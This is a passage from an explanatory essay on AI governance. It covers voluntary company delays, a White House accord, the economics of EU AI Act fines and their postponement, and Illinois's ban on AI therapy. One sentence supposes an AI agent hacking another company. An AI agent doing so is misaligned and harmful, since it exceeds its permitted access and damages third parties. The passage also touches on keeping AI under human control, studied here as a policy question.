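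The gap between the two waits suggests how much restraint a company thinks it can sustain alone. Investors might add to the pressure, since Anthropic had gone public only 11 days before the announcement. Its share price had already fallen below the offer price before the announcement, so the fall does not show that investors punished the delay.

Amodei called for slower AI development in September, and in November he argued that only a law could make all companies comply. He proposed mandatory tests and audits, and a regulator that could block dangerous models. Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. This agreement between rivals is encouraging, but a company may support limits in public and still oppose a law that would enforce them. Leading companies may also gain from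 rules that are expensive for smaller competitors to follow.

None of these events tests whether people would keep control of a fully automated economy. The companies still depended on human engineers, and people decided when to stop. Most of the delays were also meant to keep AI secure or under control, which a company can do while it helps its customers replace their workers. An AI agent that hacks another company causes alarm within days, but a slow fall in people's share of capital might not.

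### Voluntary promises and binding laws

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). But the accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. The *e* in the earlier formula is therefore zero unless customers, employees or investors punish the company.

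The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales. If oversight costs 1% of sales, a company saves money by skipping it unless it expects the maximum fine at least once every three years. If oversight costs 5%, even the maximum fine every year would be less than the savings, so regulators would also have to use their power to take the system off the market.

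Binding laws can also change before they take effect. The EU postponed its high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains. The EU wanted to give companies more time and reduce their costs. A government worried about falling behind can thus weaken a protection without repealing it.

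Narrower laws can be stronger. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative tasks. If replacing a therapist saves $100 per session and each session counts as a violation, a company loses money once the state imposes the full fine for more than 1% of sessions. The ban also applies to every provider in the state, so a clinic that keeps human therapists does not have to compete with local clinics that replace them.

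However, Illinois can enforce this ban without endangering its budget because it does not depend on taxes from companies that sell AI therapy. If AI companies paid most of a government's taxes, even a small fine might lead some of them to move elsewhere. If the government lost a tenth of its revenue, it would have less money for the people the law was meant to protect, and its neighbours would have a reason to offer those companies weaker rules.
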